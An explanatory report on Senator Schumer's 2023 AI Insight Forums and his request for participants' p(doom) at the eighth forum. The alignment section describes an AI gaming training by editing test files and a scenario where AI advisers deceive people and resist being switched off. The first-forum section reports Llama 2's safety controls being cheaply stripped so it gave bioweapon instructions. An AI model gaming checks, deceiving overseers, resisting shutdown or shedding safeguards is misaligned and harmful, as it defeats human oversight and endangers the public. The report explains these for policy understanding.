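# Schumer's 2023 AI Insight Forums and the p(doom) Question

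## The nine forums and the meaning of p(doom)

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that US senators hosted between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York and then the Senate majority leader, convened them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Company heads, researchers, union leaders and campaigners advised the Senate on what AI laws to write. At the eighth forum, on the gravest risks, Schumer asked each participant for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster.

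The Senate majority leader heads the party with the most seats and largely decides which bills come to a vote and when. Schumer still had limited power to pass a law on AI in 2023. Democrats and the independents who sided with them held 51 of the 100 seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so any AI law needed Republican support. Committees, each with its own field, also do most of the drafting, and AI spans many of those fields.

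### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

Schumer presented his plan, the SAFE Innovation Framework, on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript from CSIS (2023), he calls innovation its "North Star". The four letters of SAFE stand for concerns that innovation has to respect. Security covers hostile states and rogue groups, and also the jobs that AI could take. Accountability covers the tracking of children, racial bias in hiring and the use of artists' work without compensation. Foundations refers to the foundations of democracy, especially elections. Explainability means that users can find out why a system gave one answer rather than another.

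The framework was a list of aims and questions, not a bill, and it had little to do with doomsday. The dangers under its four headings come mostly from people who misuse AI or companies that deploy it carelessly. Schumer mentions uncontrollable machines only in passing, as "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether". But his list of topics for the autumn already included guarding against doomsday scenarios, so he had the subject of the eighth forum in mind almost six months ahead.

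Schumer thought relying on hearings would be too slow and that their format was wrong for the task. In a typical hearing, witnesses give opening statements and then each senator has five minutes for questions, often on a different issue from the previous senator's. Schumer argued that Congress would not find the right policies that way: "By the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new." Congress also had no long history of AI law to build on, as it has in labour or defence, and the experts themselves were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He wanted people who disagreed to argue around one table and do "years of work in a matter of months".

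The argument is stronger on form than on speed. Schumer left the writing of bills to the committees, telling guests in September, in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, that senators would listen and learn, and then rely on their committees to lead the way. The forums therefore added a stage to the usual path of a bill. Hearings were not always slow, either. Before the first forum met, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill on AI companies' legal liability that drew on two hearings of their own. But the forums could plausibly speed up the education of senators, most of whom sat on no committee that was studying AI closely.

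### The calendar and the format

The dates and participant numbers below come from Gabby Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), a running record of the meetings she kept for the online journal Tech Policy Press.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum, on AI in general | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
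| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and guarding against doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 places, a few of which went to people who attended twice. The subjects changed slightly after the June speech. Schumer had first grouped alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, with transparency, but by December it was grouped with doomsday. The eighth forum's title no longer included the word "doomsday" in the policy roadmap that the four hosts published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which lists it as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

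The hosts set aside six hours for the first forum but much less for later ones, with three hours for the second and two for the fourth and the eighth. In a two-hour meeting with sixteen or seventeen guests, each guest had about seven minutes, less the time the senators took. The hosts asked participants for a written statement of up to five pages beforehand, and the Senate later published most of these. For many participants, the statement is the fullest first-hand account of what they wanted senators to know.

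According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the senators "acted as moderators" and tried to get the experts to challenge one another. They invited every other senator and the relevant staff. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, but they could not question the guests. Schumer himself asked who thought government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and reported afterwards that every participant had raised a hand. He was thus polling all the participants from the first forum, well before he asked for probabilities.

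The hosts kept reporters out, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and others criticised at the time, and the Senate published no transcript. Outsiders know about the discussions only from the senators' prepared remarks, the written statements and what participants told journalists afterwards.

### A public hearing on the same subject

Some of the same people had already discussed the same dangers at an ordinary public hearing. On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Blumenthal, heard three witnesses: Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who did some of the basic research behind today's AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Judiciary Committee's printed record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists the five senators present. The witnesses took an oath.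 An audience filled the room, and more people waited outside.

The public record contains what each person said that afternoon, in order and by name. It also includes the witnesses' prepared statements, and Russell's is about twenty pages long, four times the limit for a forum statement. Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" in his opening remarks, so senators could raise the subject outside a closed meeting.

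Bengio and Russell returned in December for the eighth forum, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Jared Kaplan. This time there were seventeen experts instead of three, and they disagreed far more, as Schumer had wanted. Senator turnout was only slightly higher. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists two senators who attended at least part of the meeting, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, although guests and congressional staff made the room more crowded than usual.

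### AGI, alignment and loss of control

The fears behind the eighth forum mostly concern AI more capable than anything available in 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Definitions vary, so people who agree about the technology can disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers train the system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing the goals into it line by line. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, described the problem to Australia's ABC News in *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). If trainers judge a system's computer programs by whether they pass a set of tests, the system can earn its reward either by writing a good program or by editing the file that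 contains the tests. A trainer who looks only at the result rewards both, and may teach the system to cheat.

Loss of control is a future in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. In Cotra's version, this happens gradually. Companies and armies rely on AI advisers until they cannot compete without them. People then notice that the systems have been deceiving them, try to switch the systems off, and end up in conflict with a more advanced power.

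Loss of control and extinction are separate outcomes, since people might survive under AI systems they no longer direct, and AI could contribute to extinction while under somebody's control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. On the first path, a system that helps a terrorist design a virus may be doing exactly what its user asked. Somebody who gives a p(doom) may have either path in mind, or both.

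### How p(doom) got its name and its ambiguities

The "p" stands for probability. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the number expresses how strongly a person believes one will happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts his own estimate at 10 to 20 per cent, but according to Axios he told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

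The programmer Tim Tyler used the expression "p(doom)" as early as May 2009, in an online discussion among rationalists, a loose community whose members like to put explicit probabilities on their beliefs. He meant doom from any cause, and the narrower sense of doom from AI came later. Tyler was a sceptic who wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently.

The vagueness of "doom" bothered rationalists early on. *Disambiguating Doom*, a post from about 2010 on their website LessWrong, separates five meanings: the death of billions, the extinction of humanity, the loss of much of the future's moral value, a small total number of observers over all of history, and a failure to ever spread visibly beyond Earth. Some of these can happen without others. Humanity might recover after billions of deaths, and a permanent tyranny could ruin the future without human extinction.

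Later users of the term did not settle its meaning. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* counts social collapse after a cyberattack as a possible doom alongside extinction, and warns that the people listed use different definitions and often give no time span. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two such estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Amodei, who runs the same company, had spoken in 2025 of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is larger, but it covers a wider range of outcomes and has no time limit, so the two figures don't show which man is more worried about extinction.

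A further ambiguity is whether the speaker takes AGI for granted. Bengio told ABC News in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 per cent, and named some of the guesses behind it. He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, a chance of more than 50 per cent that AI or people using it would then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50 per cent chance of holding off such attacks. If the middle guess is 80 per cent, the product comes out at his figure:

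0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

The 80 per cent is an illustration, since Bengio said only "greater than 50". If somebody asks for the risk from AGI on the assumption that AGI arrives, the first factor becomes 1 and the same beliefs give 40 per cent. Schumer's question in December was about AGI, and he paired p(doom) with "p(hope)", the probability of a good outcome.

The expression reached the wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest chatbot model, in March. That month Russell, Bengio, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, according to Miller. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, that called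 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Neither text quantified the danger. Journalists soon asked for a number, and by July Australia's ABC News had described "What's your p(doom)?" as both a "dark in-joke" among AI experts and possibly one of the most important questions facing humanity.

The term p(doom) was still new to many readers when Schumer took it into the Senate. On 7 December, the day after the eighth forum, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as slang that was "apparently sweeping the tech world". The writer explained p(doom) as a score out of 100 and gave a personal figure of 0.05. That is one chance in 2,000 on that scale, or one in 20 if the writer meant an ordinary probability.

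## Futures described at the other eight forums

Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios took place in December, but guests had already raised the subject at the first forum in September. Over the autumn, senators also heard that AI could end most paid work, deceive voters or give China a military advantage. Most speakers described these futures without saying how likely they were or when they might happen.

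### Existential risk and open models at the first forum

At the first forum, each guest spoke for three minutes on a subject of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer told reporters that day that he took the unanimous show of hands for a government role in regulating AI as a message that Congress had "to try to act", according to the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*.

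Schumer's question was so broad that the agreement settled little. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed the licences that other companies favoured, and guests disagreed about whether AI needed a new agency. Schumer did not say what the rules should prevent, so a guest worried about biased hiring software and a guest worried about extinction could both say yes. The vote still shaped what followed. Schumer reminded guests of it at the second forum, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Miller that the regulatory question then became "what" and "how".

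*Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) bases its account of Elon Musk's warnings on one unnamed person who was in the room. According to that person, Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, told senators to worry about "deeper AI" rather than self-driving cars. He described data centres large enough to see from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend today, and said he had raised the risks of superintelligence with senior officials in China. Attendees also told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had brought up existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

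None of these accounts includes a probability or a date. Musk came closest to giving a p(doom) when he told reporters after leaving the room that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". He added that he thought the chance was low, according to Fung's CNN report, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*. He could have meant one in a million or several per cent.

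Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group known for its campaign to regulate social media, gave a much more specific warning. It concerned Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for others to download and modify. He said his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to remove the model's safety controls, and that it then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

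Two anonymous people familiar with the meeting gave this account of the exchange to the Washington Post, whose report the Press Herald reprinted. Meta declined to comment. Harris confirmed part of the account in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), where he and his colleague Aza Raskin discuss criticising Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The anonymous sources are the only basis for Zuckerberg's reply.

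The reply raises the fair question of whether the model gives an attacker anything that a search engine does not. Neither man is reported to have offered evidence, such as a comparison between people who had the model and people who had only the internet. The instructions may also have been wrong. But if Harris was right about the $800, he had weakened one of Zuckerberg's arguments. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) defended open release partly by arguing that Meta could build safeguards into its models. Those safeguards may protect ordinary users, but they do little against somebody who can cheaply remove them. Zuckerberg also argued that outsiders find and fix faults in open software, although a fix does not reach a copy that somebody has already downloaded and altered.

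Zuckerberg defended openness, but said in his prepared remarks that Meta would reconsider it if AI systems ever got "close to the level of superintelligence". He gave no date for this and no test for recognising it.

Other guests described more ordinary futures. Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry, and Sundar Pichai of Google about health and energy, according to Kang of the New York Times. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, said that working people feared worse jobs and lower pay. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to turn the discussion from AI that works too well to AI that fails. She told the Post that GPT-4's good results on the medical school entrance test did not make it fit for use in medicine.

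### Tegmark and Andreessen at the second forum

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter calling for a pause. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general systems about as capable as the brightest people, and uncontrollable "superintelligence" that far exceeds people at virtually all mental tasks. Tegmark argued that narrow and controllable systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had conceived of. He wrote that superintelligence, which the leading companies were trying to build, could "even wipe out humanity".

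Tegmark wanted to require independent audits and licences for powerful AI, and to make developers prove that their systems were safe. Nobody would get a licence for an uncontrollable system until there were sufficient procedures to control it. Since the forum's subject was innovation, he presented these rules as good for industry. He wrote that the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed poor training and oversight, and that the United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years.

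Tegmark's written statement contains no probability or date. In a later interview for the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he said that AI smarter than humans could arrive within three years. He also said that he had tried to raise superintelligence during the forum and that another speaker had recommended leaving it out. If so, senators who did not read his statement may have missed its main point.

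Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, attended the same forum. A week earlier he had published a manifesto praising technology as a source of endless growth and abundance. He argued that AI might save lives, so a pause that lets people die of preventable causes is "a form of murder", as quoted in Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). The manifesto is a public essay, not a record of what he told senators, and Axios reports no probability from it for this future. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but did not seem insurmountable.

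Andreessen's charge holds only if saving those lives requires more powerful AI than people already have, and Tegmark rejected that assumption. He said experts agreed with him but named none. His position is also easier to defend for superintelligence than for the pause he had called for in March. The letter covered all systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause would have delayed some of the controllable general systems that Tegmark considered useful.

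### Forecasts for work at the third forum

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, put both dates and probabilities on his futures. In his written statement, Korinek (2023), in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, set out three scenarios:

- AI develops like the steam engine or electricity, automating some tasks and creating new opportunities for the workers affected.
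- AI reaches human level across all work tasks in 20 years, which would be 2043.
- AI can perform all cognitive work within five years, by late 2028, and displaces white-collar workers first because robots lag behind.

Korinek gave each scenario a probability of "at least 10 percent" and called himself highly uncertain. If the three scenarios exclude one another, his probability of AGI within five years could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, since the other two account for at least 20 percent. That range is too wide to be a forecast, but it supports his advice that Congress should not bet on a single scenario.

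Korinek argued that once AI can do all cognitive work more cheaply than people, employers will pay people no more than it costs to run the AI. Capable robots would extend this to manual work. The economy could produce far more, but most people get their income from work, so without reform the result would be "mass impoverishment". Some jobs would survive because customers prefer a human or because society reserves them for humans, but he doubted there would be enough of them to hold wages up.

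He proposed a "seed UBI", a universal basic income that would start as a token payment. The government would build the payment system now, and the amounts would rise automatically if AI displaced workers on a large scale. He wrote that a full basic income would be wasteful in the steam-engine scenario because existing welfare programmes target need better and at lower cost. He also asked for a commission of AI experts and economists to study the scenarios, and for the government to produce a plan within 12 months for how it would change taxes and benefits if AGI arrived.

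Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attended the same meeting and disagreed with much of what he heard. His signed recollection, ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), came out the next day and was written to rebut the other speakers. He reports claims that AGI could be here in five years, that unemployment might reach Great Depression levels, and that AI innovation was coming like a tsunami, but he does not say who made them.

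Atkinson answered that higher productivity lowers costs, which raises wages and cuts prices, so people buy more and create jobs. He wrote that nearly every study of past technology had found no increase in unemployment. Korinek had already addressed this argument in his statement. He wrote that new jobs appeared in the past because people still had abilities that machines lacked, and that a machine with all human abilities could do the new jobs too. Studies of past technology cannot settle that question, so the two economists' dispute depends on whether AGI is near. Atkinson's only argument on that point was an analogy from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing better car engines and expecting warp drives.

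Other written statements took positions between them. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, expected AI to profoundly change what workers do but not to affect unemployment. Strain (2023) called both the fear of mass joblessness and the broader concerns about generative AI "overblown". Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, thought AI could raise productivity and wages if companies built tools to help workers, but saw them heading towards automation, surveillance and greater inequality. Patrick Gaspard, president of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that jobs would "definitely" go away. Gaspard (2023) conceded in *Patrick Gaspard's Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce* that this might be "marketing hype" but wanted the country to prepare anyway.

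### Elections, relationships and harms already under way

At the fourth forum, on high-impact uses, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan urged scepticism about products such as software that judges job candidates on video, and told Miller that some types of AI "don't even work".

The fifth forum looked ahead to the November 2024 elections. Schumer told the guests that campaigns had already released advertisements with AI-generated images. He cited a poll in which nearly six in ten American adults worried that AI would spread more false information during the elections.

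In 2020 two activists made 85,000 automated calls, mostly to Black Americans, with false warnings about voting by mail. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told Miller in an interview that with AI the callers could have chosen their targets more precisely and cloned the voice of someone the voters trusted. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that a person commits voter intimidation, whatever the tool, and that existing laws already cover some of it.

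In his prepared remarks for the sixth forum, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) warned that AI might manipulate people's emotions and take "the place of friends or significant relationships". He gave no probability or date, saying only that this was "increasingly closer to reality". The guests Miller interviewed talked mostly about privacy law and who should pay when AI causes harm, so it is unclear whether anybody discussed his warning.

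At the seventh forum, the actors' union leader Duncan Crabtree-Ireland asked for a federal right to one's own voice and likeness to protect against digital copies made without consent.

### The race with China at the ninth forum

The ninth forum met on the afternoon of 6 December, after the eighth had discussed catastrophe that morning. The fear was now that the United States would move too slowly. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) said that the country led the world in AI but that China was the only other country investing on a similar scale. He promised to discuss what adversaries could do "if we let them get ahead on advanced AI". He did not say how likely that was or when it might happen.

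Miller pieced together the discussion from interviews and unnamed sources. Schumer questioned Schmidt first, who by then chaired a think tank on technology and national security. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, who leads an engineers' union, objected to spending billions without strict oversight. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller that safeguards for civil rights had "barely taken shape". The group spent little time discussing whether to expand military AI at all.

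Schumer closed the ninth forum by listing three points of consensus: American leadership in AI strengthens national security, keeping that lead requires more defence funding, and only China can compete (*Senator Schumer Closing Remarks Ninth AI Insight Forum*, 2023). He had already made the first and third points in his opening remarks, in almost the same words.

Tegmark had warned the second forum about this kind of race. He wrote that even if the United States "won" a race to build uncontrollable AI, it could still lose its security, and humanity could possibly go extinct. If he was right, the extra speed guests wanted in the afternoon could add to the dangers they had discussed that morning, at least if it went into uncontrollable systems.

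### How much time catastrophe got

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum*, Schumer (2023) split that forum's two hours evenly between long-term risks and solutions. The sixth forum, on privacy and liability, also had two hours. The five forums of known length total 15 hours, so the eighth, on doomsday scenarios, took less than a seventh of the series. If the remaining four also ran for two hours each, the total was 23 hours and the eighth forum's share was about 9 per cent.

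This only roughly measures the attention catastrophe received. Musk, Schmidt, Harris and Tegmark raised it at earlier forums, but nobody has published how long they spent on it, and guests at the eighth forum also discussed nearer dangers such as deepfakes. Attendance varied even more than time. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, while the four hosts and two other senators attended the eighth. Most senators who heard a forum guest warn of an AI catastrophe therefore probably heard it in September, from Musk or Schmidt.

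## The p(doom) question and the answers that became known

Schumer announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums* that the eighth forum would begin at 10:30 a.m. on 6 December 2023. Hodan Omaar's written statement, *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023), gives the location as the Kennedy Caucus Room in the Russell Senate Office Building. At the start of the meeting, Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom). Only three of the seventeen guests are publicly known by name to have answered or refused, and only one of those three gave anything like a number.

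### Who was in the room

Miller lists these seventeen participants:

- From companies: Jared Kaplan of Anthropic; Aleksander Mądry, head of preparedness at OpenAI; Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics; Vijay Balasubramaniyan of Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices; and Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy on biological risks.
- From investment firms: Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund.
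- From universities: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia; and Alexander Titus of the University of Southern California.
- From research organisations and think tanks: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe; Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Hodan Omaar of ITIF; and Janet Haven of Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology.
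- From a union body and a campaign group: Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and Okezue Bell of Fidutam, which campaigns for responsible technology.

Six senators attended at least part of the meeting: the four hosts, plus Baldwin and Padilla. The law firm Akin Gump lists the same six in *"Group of Four" Senators Convene AI Forums with Focus on IP* (2023).

### What Schumer asked

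Schumer's published opening statement does not contain the p(doom) question. In it, he said that he and Young would lead the hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich the hour on solutions. He wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and said the goal was not to cause panic. He cited fears that AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen and that it could surpass the smartest humans.

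Schumer then listed what he expected the guests to discuss:

- the pros and cons of releasing AI models openly;
- the push to build an AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god";
- how advanced systems will behave towards one another as people supervise them less;
- how many more breakthroughs separate language models such as ChatGPT from superintelligence;
- whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI.

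He also asked for new metaphors. He was tired of hearing AI compared to fire or electricity, which he considered less harmful than AI, and to nuclear power or bioweapons, which he considered more dangerous than most uses of AI.

None of this includes a request for a probability, so the evidence that Schumer asked for one comes from people who were there. Sources in the room told Axios about the question the same day, and Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* adds that Schumer confirmed the topic had come up. Miller heard about it from participants in the following two days. Schumer probably asked the question just after his prepared remarks, since he had said he would start the discussion of risks.

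Axios and Miller describe Schumer's question slightly differently, and neither quotes his exact words. Axios reports that he asked all the participants for their p(doom), which it explains as the probability of AGI "being disastrous for humanity". Miller writes that Schumer asked for two figures, p(doom) and p(hope), both for AGI, and gave each guest thirty seconds or less.

In both accounts, guests had to decide for themselves which outcomes counted, over what period, and whether to assume that AGI would arrive, as is usual with questions about p(doom). Miller mentions both p(doom) and p(hope), though no account of the meeting includes anyone's p(hope). The two figures need not add up to 100 per cent, because somebody who expected AGI to have good and bad effects, like most technologies, could have given a low number for both.

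Casado later described the question in a third way. *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024) is the transcript of his on-stage interview with Young in March 2024, at an event held by Casado's firm. Casado told Young that "you asked me this question" at the forum, which could mean Young personally or the hosts as a group. He defined p(doom) as the probability of a catastrophic event for humanity, without mentioning AGI, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count too. The two reports from December are the better guide to the wording, because Casado was speaking three months later and in the last minute of an interview. But his version suggests that the guests may not all have understood the question in the same way.

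At thirty seconds each, seventeen answers would take eight and a half minutes, about a seventh of the hour set aside for risks. Thirty seconds is enough time to give a number and explain it in a sentence or two, but not to agree on what counts as doom.

### The answers

The table gives every response to the question on the day that has become public.

| Who | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon | A p(doom) "somewhere in the double digits" | Miller, who interviewed him |
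| Stuart Russell | Rejected the question | Russell, in an interview with Miller |
| Hodan Omaar | No number; about the same range as for other hypothetical, unproven risks | Omaar, in an interview with Miller |
| "A number of people", unnamed | Zero | Russell, in an interview with Miller |
| Other participants, unnamed | Declined to say | An anonymous participant, to Axios |
| Chuck Schumer | Declined to give his own figure when a reporter asked | Axios |

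Bourgon's answer could mean anything from 10 to 99 per cent. He told Miller that he did not find it useful to give an exact number, because a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette were all "unacceptably high". Those odds are 50 per cent, 25 per cent and, with one bullet in six chambers, about 17 per cent. He gave them as examples of unacceptable risk, so none is necessarily his own estimate.

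Russell told Miller that the threat was "a decision problem" rather than a probability, because people are still deciding what will happen. As an example of the kind of risk she had in mind, Omaar cited physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. The comparison makes her estimate sound very low, but she chose not to give a number.

The report that some guests answered zero is the hardest to assess. It comes only from Russell, who strongly disagreed with those guests and said that nearly all of them had a financial interest in the matter. He gave no names or count, but his account fits the anonymous participant's remark to Axios that the answers were "all over the place". It is also unclear how literally the guests meant it. A probability of zero strictly means that a disaster is impossible, but a person with thirty seconds to answer might say "zero" about a risk too small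 to worry about.

No transcript exists and nobody has published a tally, so it is impossible to work out an average or say how many guests refused. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, discussed the meeting twelve days later on a podcast by two critics of the AI industry, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In the episode, *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), he said he believed much of the discussion at the forums took place essentially under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. That would explain why so many of the sources are anonymous. He also said this was one forum for which he wished there were a complete transcript.

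There is no reported answer from the other fourteen participants, although several have expressed views that look like one. Bengio, for example, told ABC News in July that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 per cent. In December he may have said the same, changed his mind or declined to answer.

A week after the forum, Ng came close to giving a figure in a letter to his readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He called the meeting a "rousing dialogue" and wrote that the probability of a misaligned AI wiping out humanity by accident seemed "vanishingly small". But he named deliberate use of AI by a person or state to do harm as the main doomsday risk that deserved more study, so his p(doom) for all causes could be higher than his estimate for accidents. He does not mention in the letter what he told Schumer.

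The guests' written statements don't supply the missing answers. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen, with none from Ballantyne or Chang. The hosts had asked for the statements before the meeting, so they show what guests planned to argue, not how they answered the p(doom) question, which Schumer had left out of his prepared text.

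In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) called human extinction the most likely outcome if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they solve alignment. Because this claim is conditional, reading it as a p(doom) of more than 50 per cent could be misleading. His overall figure also depends on how likely he thinks it is that governments will stop such systems from being built, or that researchers will solve alignment first.

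### The discussion that followed

According to Akin Gump, after the opening round Schumer mostly asked whether anyone could build AGI and whether it should be the biggest worry among doomsday scenarios. Bell told Miller that the second question was among the most contentious. Many attendees thought that AGI was possible and would come very soon, but they disagreed about whether it was the main danger. Many attendees argued that dealing with present problems would also help prevent long-term ones. Bell's organisation warned that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into risks to humanity's existence.

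This disagreement makes the p(doom) answers harder to interpret. Schumer asked about AGI, so a guest who feared a catastrophe from less advanced AI could honestly have given a low number.

Bourgon wrote that one of his main points in the discussion was that the coming general AI systems were different from earlier technology, so governments could not reuse "the same playbook" from the last fifty years. According to Miller, Bourgon also argued that any system that can act in ways its designers did not intend poses a common-sense risk.

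The guests also discussed whether people who raised the alarm about AI were genuinely afraid or wanted rules that would keep competitors out of the market. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the second explanation. The day before the forum, Axios reported hearing repeated complaints that doomsday scenarios distracted from more common or short-term risks and that established companies used them as a scare tactic. Omaar told Axios at the time that policymakers should "remain clear-eyed" about such scenarios. After the forum, she called the meeting "constructive".

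Some attendees wanted more time for solutions, even though the hosts had given solutions half the meeting. Russell complained to Miller that many people had said there was no risk, but nobody had claimed to know how to control AGI. He thought only someone with a solution was entitled to be sceptical. That is too strict, since a person can also doubt the risk because they doubt that AGI is coming. His argument works better against the attendees who thought AGI would arrive very soon.

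### Schumer's four points of agreement

At the end of the morning, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree":

1. AI is "the ultimate dual-use technology", with enormous potential if people manage it well and both immediate and long-term risks if they do not.
2. Competition among open-source developers could help to make AI safer, but only if the leading developers take a more modular and open approach.
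3. The country needs enforceable guardrails so that unscrupulous companies do not start a race to the bottom. These should cover short-term risks, such as bias and false information, as well as long-term ones.
4. Research on alignment is key to reducing the existential risk from AI, and the federal government should help to ensure that it happens quickly and in the United States.

Nobody has reported a vote or show of hands on these points, though there was one at the first forum on whether government should have a role. Schumer had made the first point before the discussion, using the same phrase about dual-use technology in his opening statement. The second point went further than his opening remarks, in which he had described open release as having pros and cons.

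The fourth point is hard to reconcile with the answers. If Russell was right that a number of guests had put their p(doom) at zero, those guests saw no existential risk from AGI for alignment research to reduce. They could still have supported the research for other reasons, such as making AI products more reliable. Schumer's list probably reflects his own view of what most of the room could accept. It gives no probability and does not mention that he had asked for one.

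### Reactions on the day and afterwards

Participants seem to have been more surprised by the setting than by the question, which was already familiar in AI circles. One told Axios that it had been "kind of surreal", and others described it to Miller as "surreal" and "mind boggling". Bourgon told Miller it was encouraging that senators took the subject seriously enough to talk about it.

Bender took the opposite view on the podcast with Hendrix. She called p(doom) a "completely made up number" and compared the exchange to a dorm-room conversation. She wanted lawmakers to focus on privacy, workers' rights and making companies test what they sell.

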